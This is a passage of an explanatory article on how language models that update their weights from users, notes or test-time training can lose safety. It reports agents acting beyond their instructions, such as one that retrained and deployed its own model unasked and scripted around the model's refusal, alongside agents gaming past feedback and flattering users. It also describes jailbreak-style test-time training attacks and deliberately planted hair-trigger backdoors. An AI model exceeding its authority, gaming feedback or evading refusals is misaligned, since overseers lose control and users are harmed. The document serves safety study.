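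These rules score many replies that a thumbs-up button would miss, since BlenderBot's users left most replies unrated. But they can also reward a failure that nobody liked. Suppose the online shop's assistant invents its 90-day refund rule and the customer answers, "OK, how do I send them back?" The customer has moved on, so the reply would probably get +1. If the customer discovers the mistake three messages later and complains, the −1 goes to the reply just before the complaint, and the invented rule keeps its +1. A command that deletes the wrong folder without an error message would also get +1.

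The server uses the hint much as Cursor does for Composer 2.5, measuring how it changes the probability of each token in the original reply. It combines this with the score in one training objective, where each token gets a push:

push = w₁ × score + w₂ × (log p with the hint − log p without it)

Both w₁ and w₂ are normally 1, and a positive push makes the token more probable.

Suppose a student complains that an answer sounds like a robot, and the judge scores it −1 and writes the hint "use plain, casual sentences." The answer began with a bold heading, which had a probability of 60% without the hint and 6% with it. The natural logarithm of 6/60 is about −2.3, and adding the score of −1 gives the heading a push of −3.3. The hint raised the probability of the word "so" from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.7 to the score, so its push is only −0.3. The score alone would have pushed both down equally.

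The hint term can overwhelm the rest of the training. In one run where the reward depended on outcomes, replies grew steadily longer because nothing penalized length. By the end, half of them hit the length limit. When Wang and colleagues capped the hint term, the share fell to a fifth.

In its original design, the system logs every message, score and hint, but clears the log at each weight update. Unless someone keeps a copy, each update deletes the evidence of which message taught the model a habit.

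### The student, the teaching assistant and the teacher

Wang and colleagues tested the system by having a language model play the users. One user was a student with school math problems who, according to the paper's first version, wanted help without being caught using AI. A teacher then used the same assistant to grade the work and wanted specific, friendly comments. The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights.

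The language model that played the users also scored how well the assistant's first answer to each problem matched the users' preferences. The untrained assistant scored 0.17.

| Training signal | After 8 weight updates | After 16 weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

After 36 problems, the assistant had dropped bold type and numbered steps and wrote solutions as short, casual paragraphs. The student asked for this style, which would be harmless in an email to a friend. In homework, it helps the student deceive the teacher, who can't object through the training signal because the judge reads only the student's messages. This involves no false statements, and every score is correct under the judge's rules.

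The teacher's preferences also strongly affected the assistant's feedback. Before training, its whole comment on one correct solution was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards it wrote several sentences of praise with emojis, calling the student's work brilliant. That praise was for correct work, but in April 2025 GPT-4o gave users similar praise regardless of the quality of their work.

The revised version of the paper counts how many sessions the assistant needed before it matched what a user wanted. It adds a third simulated user, a teaching assistant who wants detailed comments. The assistant needed 10.3 sessions on average when all three users trained one model together, compared with 15.0 when each user had a separately trained model and 15.1 when the assistant kept its memory as text.

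So personal weights were no faster than written notes, which a person can read and delete. The gain came from sharing weights, probably in part because three users fill a batch of 16 samples sooner than one does, so each benefits from more updates per session. The teaching assistant and the teacher also both want fuller comments on homework. Wang and colleagues chose three users who could all be satisfied at once, and the result might be quite different for users who want opposite things.

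The revised paper contradicts itself about the simulated student. The main text describes a student who wants homework that does not look written by AI, but the instructions in the appendix tell the student to ask for explanations and never to ask the assistant to hide its help. The 10.3 sessions may therefore measure how quickly the assistant learned to explain math more simply, rather than how quickly it learned to disguise its writing.

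The method can train either personal or shared weights. A person with a private server trains only their own, but everyone whose assistant connects to the same server trains the same weights. In the three-user version, the student's writing preferences therefore affect the model that the teacher uses for grading.

Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that trains on them directly, and they call for stronger filtering. They add that a model trained on one person's conversations may contain private information, which would make it attractive to attackers. The malicious instructions might also come from someone other than the user. Tool outputs count as what comes next too, so a stranger who controls a web page the assistant opens could in principle influence a score or a hint.

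### Learning from the user's next message without a judge

A training signal can come from the next message even without a judge or a hint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the model its own earlier conversation again, this time with the user's follow-up included and labeled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model isn't asked to write anything new. The method only compares how probable each token of the original reply is in the two situations:

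signal for a token = log (p with the follow-up ÷ p without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given that reply, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes them rarer. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the user's reply.

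The method worked on real conversations. The researchers took about 14,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection, choosing ones with signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for corrections. After training on these, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, won 51.9% of comparisons on a test of general helpfulness, up from 49.3%. It followed checkable instructions 85.0% of the time, up from 83.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the helpfulness test (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at hard math and coding prompts. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on both tests and got slightly worse at the hard prompts.

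Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the chatbot replies in the same data did not produce these gains, and its helpfulness score fell to 18.9%. Many of those replies came from older models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitation reinforces even the replies that annoyed users, whereas self-distillation can make them less likely.

The tests cover helpfulness, instruction following, writing, math, coding and knowledge. None measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or tells users unwelcome truths. The word "alignment" in the paper's title mostly means matching what users want.

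#### What the follow-up rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions about how users write and how the model reads them, the signal for a whole reply equals the user's own hidden reward for that reply, minus a normalizing term. Training therefore favors what the current user wants. If the user's interests conflict with those of the shop, or of a teacher who will read the homework, the objective doesn't account for the other party's interests.

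The paper acknowledges that follow-ups may reward evasive, misleading or policy-violating answers, and that users could steer a personalized model toward unsafe behavior over time. The method ignores irrelevant follow-ups fairly well. For example, when a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the signals are near zero. But it does not distinguish a well-meant correction from a hostile one. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests adding principles to the prompt used to reinterpret the reply, so that the model weighs the user's feedback against them, but this was not tested.

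The problem could arise without any hostility. Suppose a customer wants to return opened headphones, and the shop's assistant correctly says that the shop accepts only unopened goods. The customer writes, "Everyone else takes them back, surely you can make an exception." If the model tends to give in to pushback, reading this message makes it less likely to state the true rule, and training carries that change over to future customers. If the model would still state the rule after reading the message, the probabilities barely change and training has little effect. The method therefore makes permanent the concessions that the model would have made anyway in its next reply. The Oxford group's essay predicted that honest pushback would wear away refusals, and this would be one way for that to happen.

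The method requires a follow-up message from the user, so a customer who gives up and closes the window contributes no training data. The researchers had to leave out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the curated collection because they ended after a single reply.

#### Adapting to one simulated user, and back again

The researchers also trained models for individual users, again played by language models. For a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. It matched, and sometimes beat, a model that had the user's full profile in its context.

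In another run, the simulated user reversed every preference after 250 exchanges, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon adapted. In a third run, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, and the model learned each new one without losing the earlier ones.

A lesson in weights can therefore be temporary, provided that the user's later messages push the other way.

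### A personal add-on that outlives its model

Some researchers leave the model's main weights frozen and write each person's history into an adapter. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, do this without any training at the time of use. A separate network reads each finished session and compresses it into a block of numbers of fixed size. A small learned gate mixes that block into the memory from earlier sessions, and a decoder turns the result into a LoRA adapter for the model. The rule for the mixing is:

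new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × latest session

The gate sets z to a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. If z were always 0.9, a session would make up 10% of the memory when it arrived and about 3.5% after ten more sessions. The invented refund rule would fade in the same way, but the memory would hold no separate record of that session that someone could delete.

On PERMA, a test of whether an assistant keeps track of a user's preferences across sessions, RPMem scored 85.52% with Qwen3-8B. That was 12.98 percentage points above the best text-based method, which put the whole history into the context. On another test, a text-based system did better when only ten turns separated a stated preference from the question about it, scoring 81.3% to RPMem's 69.8%. At 300 turns, RPMem scored 74.8% and the text-based system 73.5%. Zhao and colleagues still consider stored text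 valuable when an answer needs precise evidence and a source.

Resetting the memory clears a bad lesson from the adapter, but replacing the underlying model does not, because the compressed memory is independent of the model and the developer only has to train a new decoder for it. Zhao and colleagues designed it this way so that users would not lose their history, but the same design would carry a bad habit into a new model that was never part of the conversation where the habit began.

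### The same instruction in the context and in the weights

None of these experiments isolates the effect of moving information into weights, because the models saw different information depending on the method. Zhang, He and colleagues at ByteDance and Zhejiang University made the comparison more directly in *Cortex* (2026). They gave a model a piece of context, measured how its behavior changed, trained that change into the weights, removed the context and measured again.

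Given the context, the model generates its own training data by writing and answering questions for which that context might matter. Cortex then trains a version of the model without the context to match the version with it, both in the probabilities assigned to each token and in the internal values at each layer. Only newly added weights change. In the Synaptic variant, these are small low-rank changes to existing parts of the network, much like LoRA. The Structural variant adds a few new units to each layer.

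Developers can merge both kinds into the model's ordinary weights. A developer who does this without keeping a separate copy no longer has an adapter to delete.

To measure the result, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of the context's effect survives:

share recovered = (score after training, without the context − original score) ÷ (score with the context − original score)

If a model scores 20 on its own, 80 with the context, and 77 without the context after training, it has kept 57 of the 60 points the context added, so the share is 95%. A second figure, retention, is the model's performance outside the intended change as a percentage of its performance before training.

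#### Personas that remain after the instruction is gone

Two of the contexts were persona instructions of roughly 350 tokens each. One was to be power-seeking, and a language model judged the model's answers to 200 open questions. The other described psychopathic tendencies, and the test was whether the model chose matching answers to 1,000 items from Anthropic's published model evaluations. Psychopathy here is only a label for a pattern of answers.

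On Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Cortex recovered about 95–100% of the persona's effect after the researchers removed the instruction. This figure appears to come from the power-seeking test, since Zhang and colleagues report it alongside a fluency score that only that test has.

After the training, the model gives nearly the same answers when its whole input is an ordinary question, so nothing in the context reveals the persona. Zhang and colleagues planted the persona deliberately, without any user involvement. The result still matters for systems that write long-running conversations into weights, because a user who had the assistant play a ruthless character for a month might find that it still acts like that character after being asked to stop.

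There is little evidence on how far a persona spreads. Zhang and colleagues class a persona as a global change, meant to affect behavior across topics, including answers outside the test questions. For power-seeking, they checked retention by whether the answers read fluently, which they note does not measure whether the model kept its broader abilities. A model that became more ruthless in its medical or financial advice could have passed if it stayed fluent. The psychopathy test had no retention check.

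#### Damage outside the target

The other tasks give a better idea of the side effects.

| What went into the weights | Model | Share of the context's effect recovered | Retention | What retention measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking persona | Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models | 95–100% | 99–100% | Fluency of the same answers |
| Refusing questions about particular subjects | GPT-OSS-20B | 97–100% | 76–83% | Related facts and general reasoning |
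| 50 changed facts, one after another | Qwen2.5-14B | 81–89% | 97–99.8% | General knowledge and math |
| Lessons from a text game, Structural | GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 95% | General knowledge and math |
| Lessons from a text game, Synaptic | GPT-OSS-20B | 101% | 23% | General knowledge and math |

The refusal experiment comes closest to testing leakage. Zhang and colleagues wrote instructions not to answer questions about ten well-known entities and trained those instructions into the weights. They then asked about neighboring subjects that the model was still supposed to discuss. Across three models, scores on those neighboring questions fell by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100, while scores on a general reasoning test fell by at most 3.3 points. If the shop trained its assistant never to discuss one recalled product, the assistant might become less helpful about similar products but stay just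 as helpful about delivery times.

Damage could also spread much further. In the text-game rows, two versions of the same model learned the same lessons about equally well, but the Synaptic variant kept only 23% of its performance on general knowledge and math. Anyone who tested only the game would have missed this loss.

A model can also state a fact stored in its weights but fail to apply it. After learning the 50 changed facts, the Structural version gave the new fact in 95% of direct answers but used it correctly in only 49% of questions that needed a further inference. A model that had learned the invented refund rule might state it nearly every time. But when asked whether headphones bought in March could still be returned in May, it might apply the true rule half the time, and a careful customer could notice the contradiction and ask about it.

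Training on advice can even help more than having it in the context. On the text game, Qwen2.5 recovered 128–133% of the gain from written advice, so it played better after training than with the advice in its context. On a customer-service test, however, the Synaptic variant succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the untrained model, although its general abilities were almost intact.

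Later lessons can also overwrite earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues stopped rehearsing old questions during training, accuracy on a fact after 25 further edits fell from above 96% to 40.5% with the Structural variant and 8.0% with the Synaptic one, even though the weights that stored the fact were frozen. How long a lesson lasts therefore depends heavily on what the developer trains next.

### Losing safety through weights and through notes

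Nobody in the Cortex experiments checked whether the model still refused harmful requests after learning something useful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied exactly this kind of side effect in agents that improve themselves, and they measured it separately for agents that change their weights and agents that only accumulate notes. (They also found problems in agents that build their own tools or rearrange their own workflows.)

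#### Learning through the model

To study weights, researchers examined published models trained on self-generated data. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. In AgentGen, a model invents environments and practices planning in them. Neither method involved users, and neither was meant to teach anything harmful, unlike experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model on insecure code to see what else changes.

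All of these models were less safe after self-training, on tests that covered harmful requests, risky code and unsafe actions by agents. To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero training for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually during training, and comparing neighboring checkpoints can miss such a slow change.

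A third model, SEAgent, operates a computer by looking at the screen, and it trained on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards. The training focused on completing tasks, and refusing a task doesn't complete it, which may be why the model lost this caution.

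#### Learning through memory

To study memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent with a different design despite its similar name. It solved a set of real programming problems in three rounds and summarized the strategies that had worked as text. Its model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights, stayed frozen. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context.

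Adding the notes cut the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code. The notes were about ordinary programming, and adding them did not change the model's weights.

Shao and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the shop's refund problem. They gave agents a new request along with records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each had received. They describe a service agent that notices that refunds go with good feedback and starts offering refunds nobody has asked for. In a medical case where reassurance had received better feedback, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across 40 cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude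 Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action with the best past feedback, at the expense of the user or the business, more than 60% of the time.

This is reward hacking without any training. The agent's records contain what it learned, and an employee reading them could notice that every successful case ended in a refund.

#### Whether one route is worse

The study does not show whether notes or weight changes reduce safety more, because it tested them on different models. The models whose weights changed had between 7 and 70 billion weights, while the model that used notes had 480 billion. Some of the smaller ones were base models, not yet trained as assistants, so they had less safety to lose. A fair comparison would teach one model the same lessons in two ways, through notes and through weight changes, and count refusals each time.

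The damage is easier to undo when it comes from notes than when it comes from changed weights. SE-Agent refuses harmful requests as before when someone runs it without the notes, while SEAgent's developers would need to roll back the weights or train the model further.

Cortex could make SE-Agent's lapse as hard to undo as SEAgent's. Among other things, it trains summaries of an agent's successful experience into weights, and SE-Agent's notes contain the same kind of summary. Cortex trains the new weights to reproduce how the model behaves with the summary present, so if the summary makes the model refuse less, the training may preserve that too. Zhang and colleagues later tested such models on general knowledge and math, but a model that refused half as often as before could have done well on both.

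## Models that update their weights while they work

Cortex trains a model on lessons that someone has already chosen. In test-time training, a model's weights change during a task, often after it receives a request and before it starts to answer. Computer vision researchers proposed the idea in 2020 to help image models handle images unlike those in their training data. Others later applied it to language models, where it helps with long documents and abstract puzzles.

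Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, describe the standard procedure. The system runs a handful of training steps on some text, writes its answer with the adjusted weights, and then restores the original ones. Some systems adjust all the weights and others only a LoRA add-on. The usual training objective is next-token prediction, which lowers this number:

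loss = −log p(text)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text. The loss for a word is 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. Each step slightly raises p.

The training text can be the user's own prompt, a few worked examples that the user supplies, or documents that a search turned up. Other systems let the model attempt a problem, score the attempts, and reinforce the better ones before it gives a final answer. As long as the system restores the original weights afterwards, a bad update affects only one answer to one user.

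### A layer that trains on every token

Yu Sun and colleagues, who had proposed the method for images, built it into the structure of a language model in 2024. Most language models use attention layers, which look back at every earlier token, so the work grows as the text gets longer. A test-time training layer keeps a summary of fixed size, and the summary is itself a tiny model with its own weights, W. For each new token the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and takes one training step:

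new W = old W − η × ∇‖W·k − v‖²

The step changes W so that the key retrieves the value. To read from its memory, the layer computes a query q from the current token and outputs W·q.

Suppose W, the key, the value and the query are all single numbers. W starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size η is 0.25. The first step moves W to 1, and a second step on the same token moves it to 1.5. If a later token produces the query 1, the layer outputs 1.5, which is close to the earlier value of 2.

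Only W changes while the model is in use. Developers train everything else beforehand, including the starting value of W and the rules for computing keys, values and queries. W resets to its starting value when a new text begins, so changes to it last for only one document or conversation and don't affect other users.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the turn of 2025, adds momentum and forgetting:

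change = β × previous change − η × ∇loss

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, so it changes the memory's weights more. The momentum term β lets the tokens just after it cause larger changes too, and α makes all changes fade. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of a change would remain after 100 more tokens. Learning more from badly predicted tokens would help the model remember one unusual clause in a long contract. But a rare mistake is also unusual, so it could change the weights more than the correct statements around it. Like Sun's layer, a Titans memory is normally reset for each new text.

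In November 2025 Google researchers extended this work under the name Nested Learning. They treat a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, some with every token and others much less often, and they built a test model called Hope this way. The fast parts behave like Titans. The slow parts are useful only if they retain what they learn for longer. If a company gave each customer a separate copy of the slow parts, a bad lesson would stay with that customer, but if all customers shared one copy, a lesson from one conversation could persist for months and reach everyone.

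### A model that writes its own training data

Researchers at MIT went further in June 2025 with SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models. In their main experiment, the model decided what to train on:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as facts that follow from it.
2. The system trains the model on those notes.
3. The system asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
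4. The share of correct answers becomes the reward for having written those notes.

Repeating this teaches the model to write notes whose content it remembers after training on them. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 33% of the questions correctly at the start, and hardly more after training on the passage itself. After training on notes it had learned to write, it answered 47% correctly.

The reward depends on whether the model remembers the passage, so a false passage works as well as a true one. If the online shop's assistant trained this way on a conversation containing the invented refund rule, it might write that a customer who bought headphones in March can return them in May even if they've been opened. Notes like this, which spell out the rule's consequences, would probably make the assistant contradict itself less than one trained with Cortex, so customers would be less likely to notice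 the error.

SEAL keeps what the model learns longer than the other designs do because that is its purpose. What it learns affects everyone who uses the updated weights. But the MIT researchers found that the model got worse at earlier passages as it took in new ones, so a lesson can fade without anyone trying to remove it.

### Whether the largest models need this

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a main reason why capable models still make poor employees. A person improves over months on the job, while a model begins every session at the same level. He did not think written notes could make up for this. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each child one try and handing the next child notes on what went wrong, a method by which no child would ever learn to play.

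Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been less worried. He said in 2025 that nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, which would let a model keep its experience as text. He said on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

The experiments with smaller models support both sides. In OpenClaw-RL, personal weights were no faster than text notes. In one Cortex test, training a model on written advice worked better than putting the advice in its context, as Patel's comparison would predict. It is unclear how well either result holds for a frontier model with a very long context.

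Most products so far do not let a model train itself while it works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, but it counts changes to an agent's scaffold (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic) as well as changes to its weights. GitHub's memory store for Copilot changes only the scaffold, and Cursor retrained Composer centrally. In May 2026 Antonelli and colleagues knew of no company that sold test-time training as a dedicated service. Researchers who wanted to try it on a hosted model used Tinker, a paid service for training LoRA add-ons.

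### Refusals that wear off

Every design above changes the weights of a model already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have known since 2023 that later training can undo those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

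Their other result matters more for a system that learns from ordinary users. After they trained the model on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless everyday instructions, the share of harmful test requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Later work found that ten harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety if it trains on them until it has nearly memorized them, and that harmless examples that differ from the rest of the data do more damage than typical ones.

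Those experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which makes lasting changes to the weights. Antonelli and colleagues asked whether test-time training also weakens refusals, even though it takes only a few steps and the system soon discards the changes.

#### What the 4% and 17% measure

Seven open models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, answered each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set ten times. Another model, Llama3 70B, judged whether each answer complied with the request. The main score is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

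This score is much higher than the rate for a single answer. If each answer had a 2% chance of being harmful, ten answers would include at least one harmful one about 18% of the time. The measure suits an attacker who can retry, but it overstates how often a person who asks once would get a harmful answer.

In the mildest condition, the model trained only on the user's prompt before answering it. The average score across the models rose from 4% to 17% when the system adjusted LoRA weights. The researchers describe this as training without any harmful data. Nobody supplied examples of harmful answers, but the prompt was itself a harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show that a harmless question, such as one about headphones, would have the same effect.

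In the few-shot condition, the attacker supplied five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a willing answer, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial." In the remaining condition, the model was trained on a similar opening for the request it was about to answer. Neither condition included instructions for doing harm. The table gives the highest score each model reached after 1, 2, 5 or 10 training steps.

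| Model | No training | Prompt only | Five examples | Opening words for this request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 18% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 18% | 96% | 80% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins, so training it to begin with "Sure" makes complying with the request the most likely continuation. The scores in the last two columns averaged 95% and 93% across all seven models with LoRA.

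The figures for training on the prompt alone are less reliable. Gemma's rise from 10% to 18% is a difference of four requests out of 50. It appeared only after one training step, and after two, five or ten steps the rate was 6% to 8%, lower than with no training. Picking the worst of four settings tends to show a rise even when training has little effect. Llama3 8B is better evidence, because its rate stayed between 20% and 24% at every setting from two steps up. The rates for the two largest models barely changed, although the training settings had not been tuned for them.

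The attack also worked on Tinker, a commercial service. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 100% with the five examples and 98% with the opening words after ten steps. The researchers put the cost at under $2. Training on the prompt alone had no effect on Tinker for either GPT-OSS 120B or Qwen3 8B.

#### Gibberish that looks harmful

Test-time training can also lead the judge to overcount harmful outputs. A model that takes several training steps on one short text can overfit and start repeating "Sure, here is" or producing nonsense. The researchers gave the judge 50 such outputs, and it labeled all of them harmful. Including them in a test set lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%.

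They added a second check for whether an answer has any real content, which brought accuracy back to 92.3%, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer also passed this check. This may explain why, on Tinker, the five-example attack on Qwen3 8B succeeded for 56% of requests after five steps but only 2% after ten. By then, the training may have led the model to produce nonsense, which counts as safe.

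#### A check on the changed weights

A provider that lets customers train a model could read all their training data, but Antonelli and colleagues propose a check that needs only the weights before and after. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. The provider keeps a secret list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a willing answer, and measures how far the customer's training lowers the perplexity of those openings:

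score = average drop in perplexity ÷ standard deviation of the drops

If the average drop is 3 and the standard deviation is 4, the score is 0.75. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model, so a score of 0.75 would raise the alarm on Llama3 8B (threshold 0.56) but not on Qwen2.5 1.5B (threshold 0.91). On four smaller models, the check caught every attack that used the five harmful examples and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless training requests.

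The researchers expect that an attacker who guessed what was on the list could keep the score low by adding a penalty to the training. They calibrated the check on the five-example attack, which changes the model far more than training on a bare prompt does. Many harmless updates could slowly make the model less cautious without any one of them lowering the perplexity enough to trigger the alarm.

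The weights return to their original values after each answer, so only the person who asked for the harmful answer gets it. The results would matter much more for a system that skipped the reset, because a model that lost its refusals in one session would start the next without them. Antonelli and colleagues didn't test such a system, but they cite a related experiment by Khattar and colleagues, in which a model reinforced its own answers during use and instructions planted in its prompts amplified the harmful tendencies it already had.

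### A model that fails on its next update

Companies usually judge a model's safety by asking it questions and reading its answers, which researchers call black-box testing. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee that a model will still be safe after one more training step.

A network with two weights, a and b, can show the idea. Its output for an input x is b × a × x. Model 1 has a = 1 and b = 1, and Model 2 has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both multiply x by 1, so they give the same output for every input.

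Now both models take one identical training step, meant to raise the output a little for x = 1, with a step size of 0.1. The rule of calculus behind training changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

| | a before | b before | a after | b after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.01 | 1.1 | 1 | 11.01 |

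Someone who looked at the weights would see at once that the models differ. Someone who only asked questions never could.

In the proof, a and b become matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Bakman and colleagues multiply one by another matrix, A, and the other by the inverse of A, so the two changes cancel out and the network's outputs stay the same. They show that someone can choose A so that one training step on a given set of data, however harmless, makes the network produce a particular forbidden answer. The more spare weights a network has, the more forbidden answers can be hidden in it.

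#### Building such a model

The proof only says that fragile models can exist. To make some, Bakman and colleagues took two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained them on two goals together:

loss = error on safe answers now + error on harmful answers after one imagined step on harmless data

The first term keeps the model well behaved in tests. The second computes what the weights would be after a step on 32 everyday examples from Alpaca, and rewards the model for misbehaving with those weights. The researchers did this for refusing harmful requests, for honesty, and for keeping quiet about facts that the model was supposed to have forgotten. They then applied a single real step and compared the results with the ordinary models. These are the figures for Llama, in percent:

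| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests (HarmfulQA) | 96.6 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 42.7 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Score on facts it should have forgotten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The harmful requests in these tests were new to the model, so it must have learned a general but hidden habit of complying.

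The trigger was less general. A step on different Alpaca examples worked as well as the original. The fragile Llama gave safe answers to 22.3% of the AdvBench requests after a step on Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, and to 92.3% after a step on school math problems. Steps a tenth of the size didn't work, because the resulting models either failed the safety tests from the start or showed no change afterwards.

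In a separate experiment, the team made Llama hide random strings of text that it would output only after an update. The number of strings it could hide grew roughly in line with the size of its LoRA add-on, as the theory predicts.

#### How likely this is without sabotage

Bakman and colleagues built the fragility in on purpose, and they don't claim that it commonly arises in normal training. Their tests on ordinary models suggest that one harmless training step usually changes little. Llama's refusals hardly changed. On AdvBench, Mistral gave safe answers to 85.2% of the requests before the step and to between 78.6% and 85.1% afterwards, depending on the data used. The largest drop amounts to about 33 more unsafe answers in a test of 500 requests. This is small compared with the loss in the fragile models, but it came from one step, and a system that learns from its users takes thousands.

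The language models also don't match the proof exactly. The proof involves two models with identical outputs, but the fragile Llama differed slightly from the ordinary one before the update. A thorough enough set of questions might in principle tell them apart. The researchers reply that a saboteur could add any known test to the first part of the training, so that the fragile model would pass that too.

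Sabotage is a realistic concern for anyone who downloads a model that strangers have modified. The online shop might pick such a model because it scores well on every public safety test, then start training it on customers' conversations. Before going live, the shop could train a copy on practice data and repeat the tests. That would catch the fragile Llama if the practice data resembled everyday instructions, but not if it consisted of math problems. Bakman and colleagues call for such tests and for methods that inspect the weights directly.

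Other researchers have tried to train refusals that survive later updates, for example by simulating hostile updates during the original training. Bakman and colleagues report that, in a later evaluation, attackers who adapted to these defenses could still get around them.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of these experiments, a person decided that the model should train. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular on September 16, 2026, describes agents that made that decision themselves.

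TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes the set-up, a routine maintenance job. A coding agent running on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models looked after an application that turned plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had made up. The application ran on the same model. Irregular told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers about kelp, and added, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access."

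In some runs, the agent fine-tuned the model and put the new version into service when it could have repaired the application's code. Nobody had told it to change any weights. Later copies of the agent would then run on the new model too.

An agent can end up retraining its own model without aiming to change itself. The model gave wrong answers about a language it had never seen, and training on examples is a standard fix for that. Unlike in SEAL's self-training, no researcher chose the reward, and apparently nobody checked the new weights before they went into use.

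Irregular planted six made-up values in the material the agent trained on, including a fake API key (a password that programs use), an email address and a home address. The retrained model could reproduce the key and both addresses without access to the original data. It did not reproduce the other three values, which were unique strings. A secret stored in one file on a server could therefore end up in the model's weights, and anyone who can question the application might be able to extract it.

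In the other test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors and told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent needed training examples in which the model answered such questions, but the model would refuse to write them. So the agent wrote a short program that contained the competitors' names and produced the examples in a loop. Training the model on them removed the refusal.

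This doesn't show that an agent would train away a refusal to help build a weapon. Irregular had planted the refusal, it protected nothing important, and the instruction had called it a fault, so removing it was arguably the job. But the maintenance agent had only the complaint to go on, and a complaint alone isn't enough to tell whether a refusal is a mistake. If the online shop told its agent that customers were unhappy about refused refunds, the agent could satisfy the request by retraining the assistant to grant them, and every customer would get the new policy.

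The experiment took place in a controlled environment that Irregular built to observe such behavior, partly to find out which conditions make it more likely. The company hasn't reported agents doing this in real businesses, though it expects them to find similar workarounds as agents become more widely used. It recommends controls wherever an agent can access a model's weights, the tools to train them, and a way to deploy the result. An agent that couldn't deploy models could still train a worse one, but customers wouldn't use it until a person had approved the switch.

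## When a rare failure spreads and when it dies out

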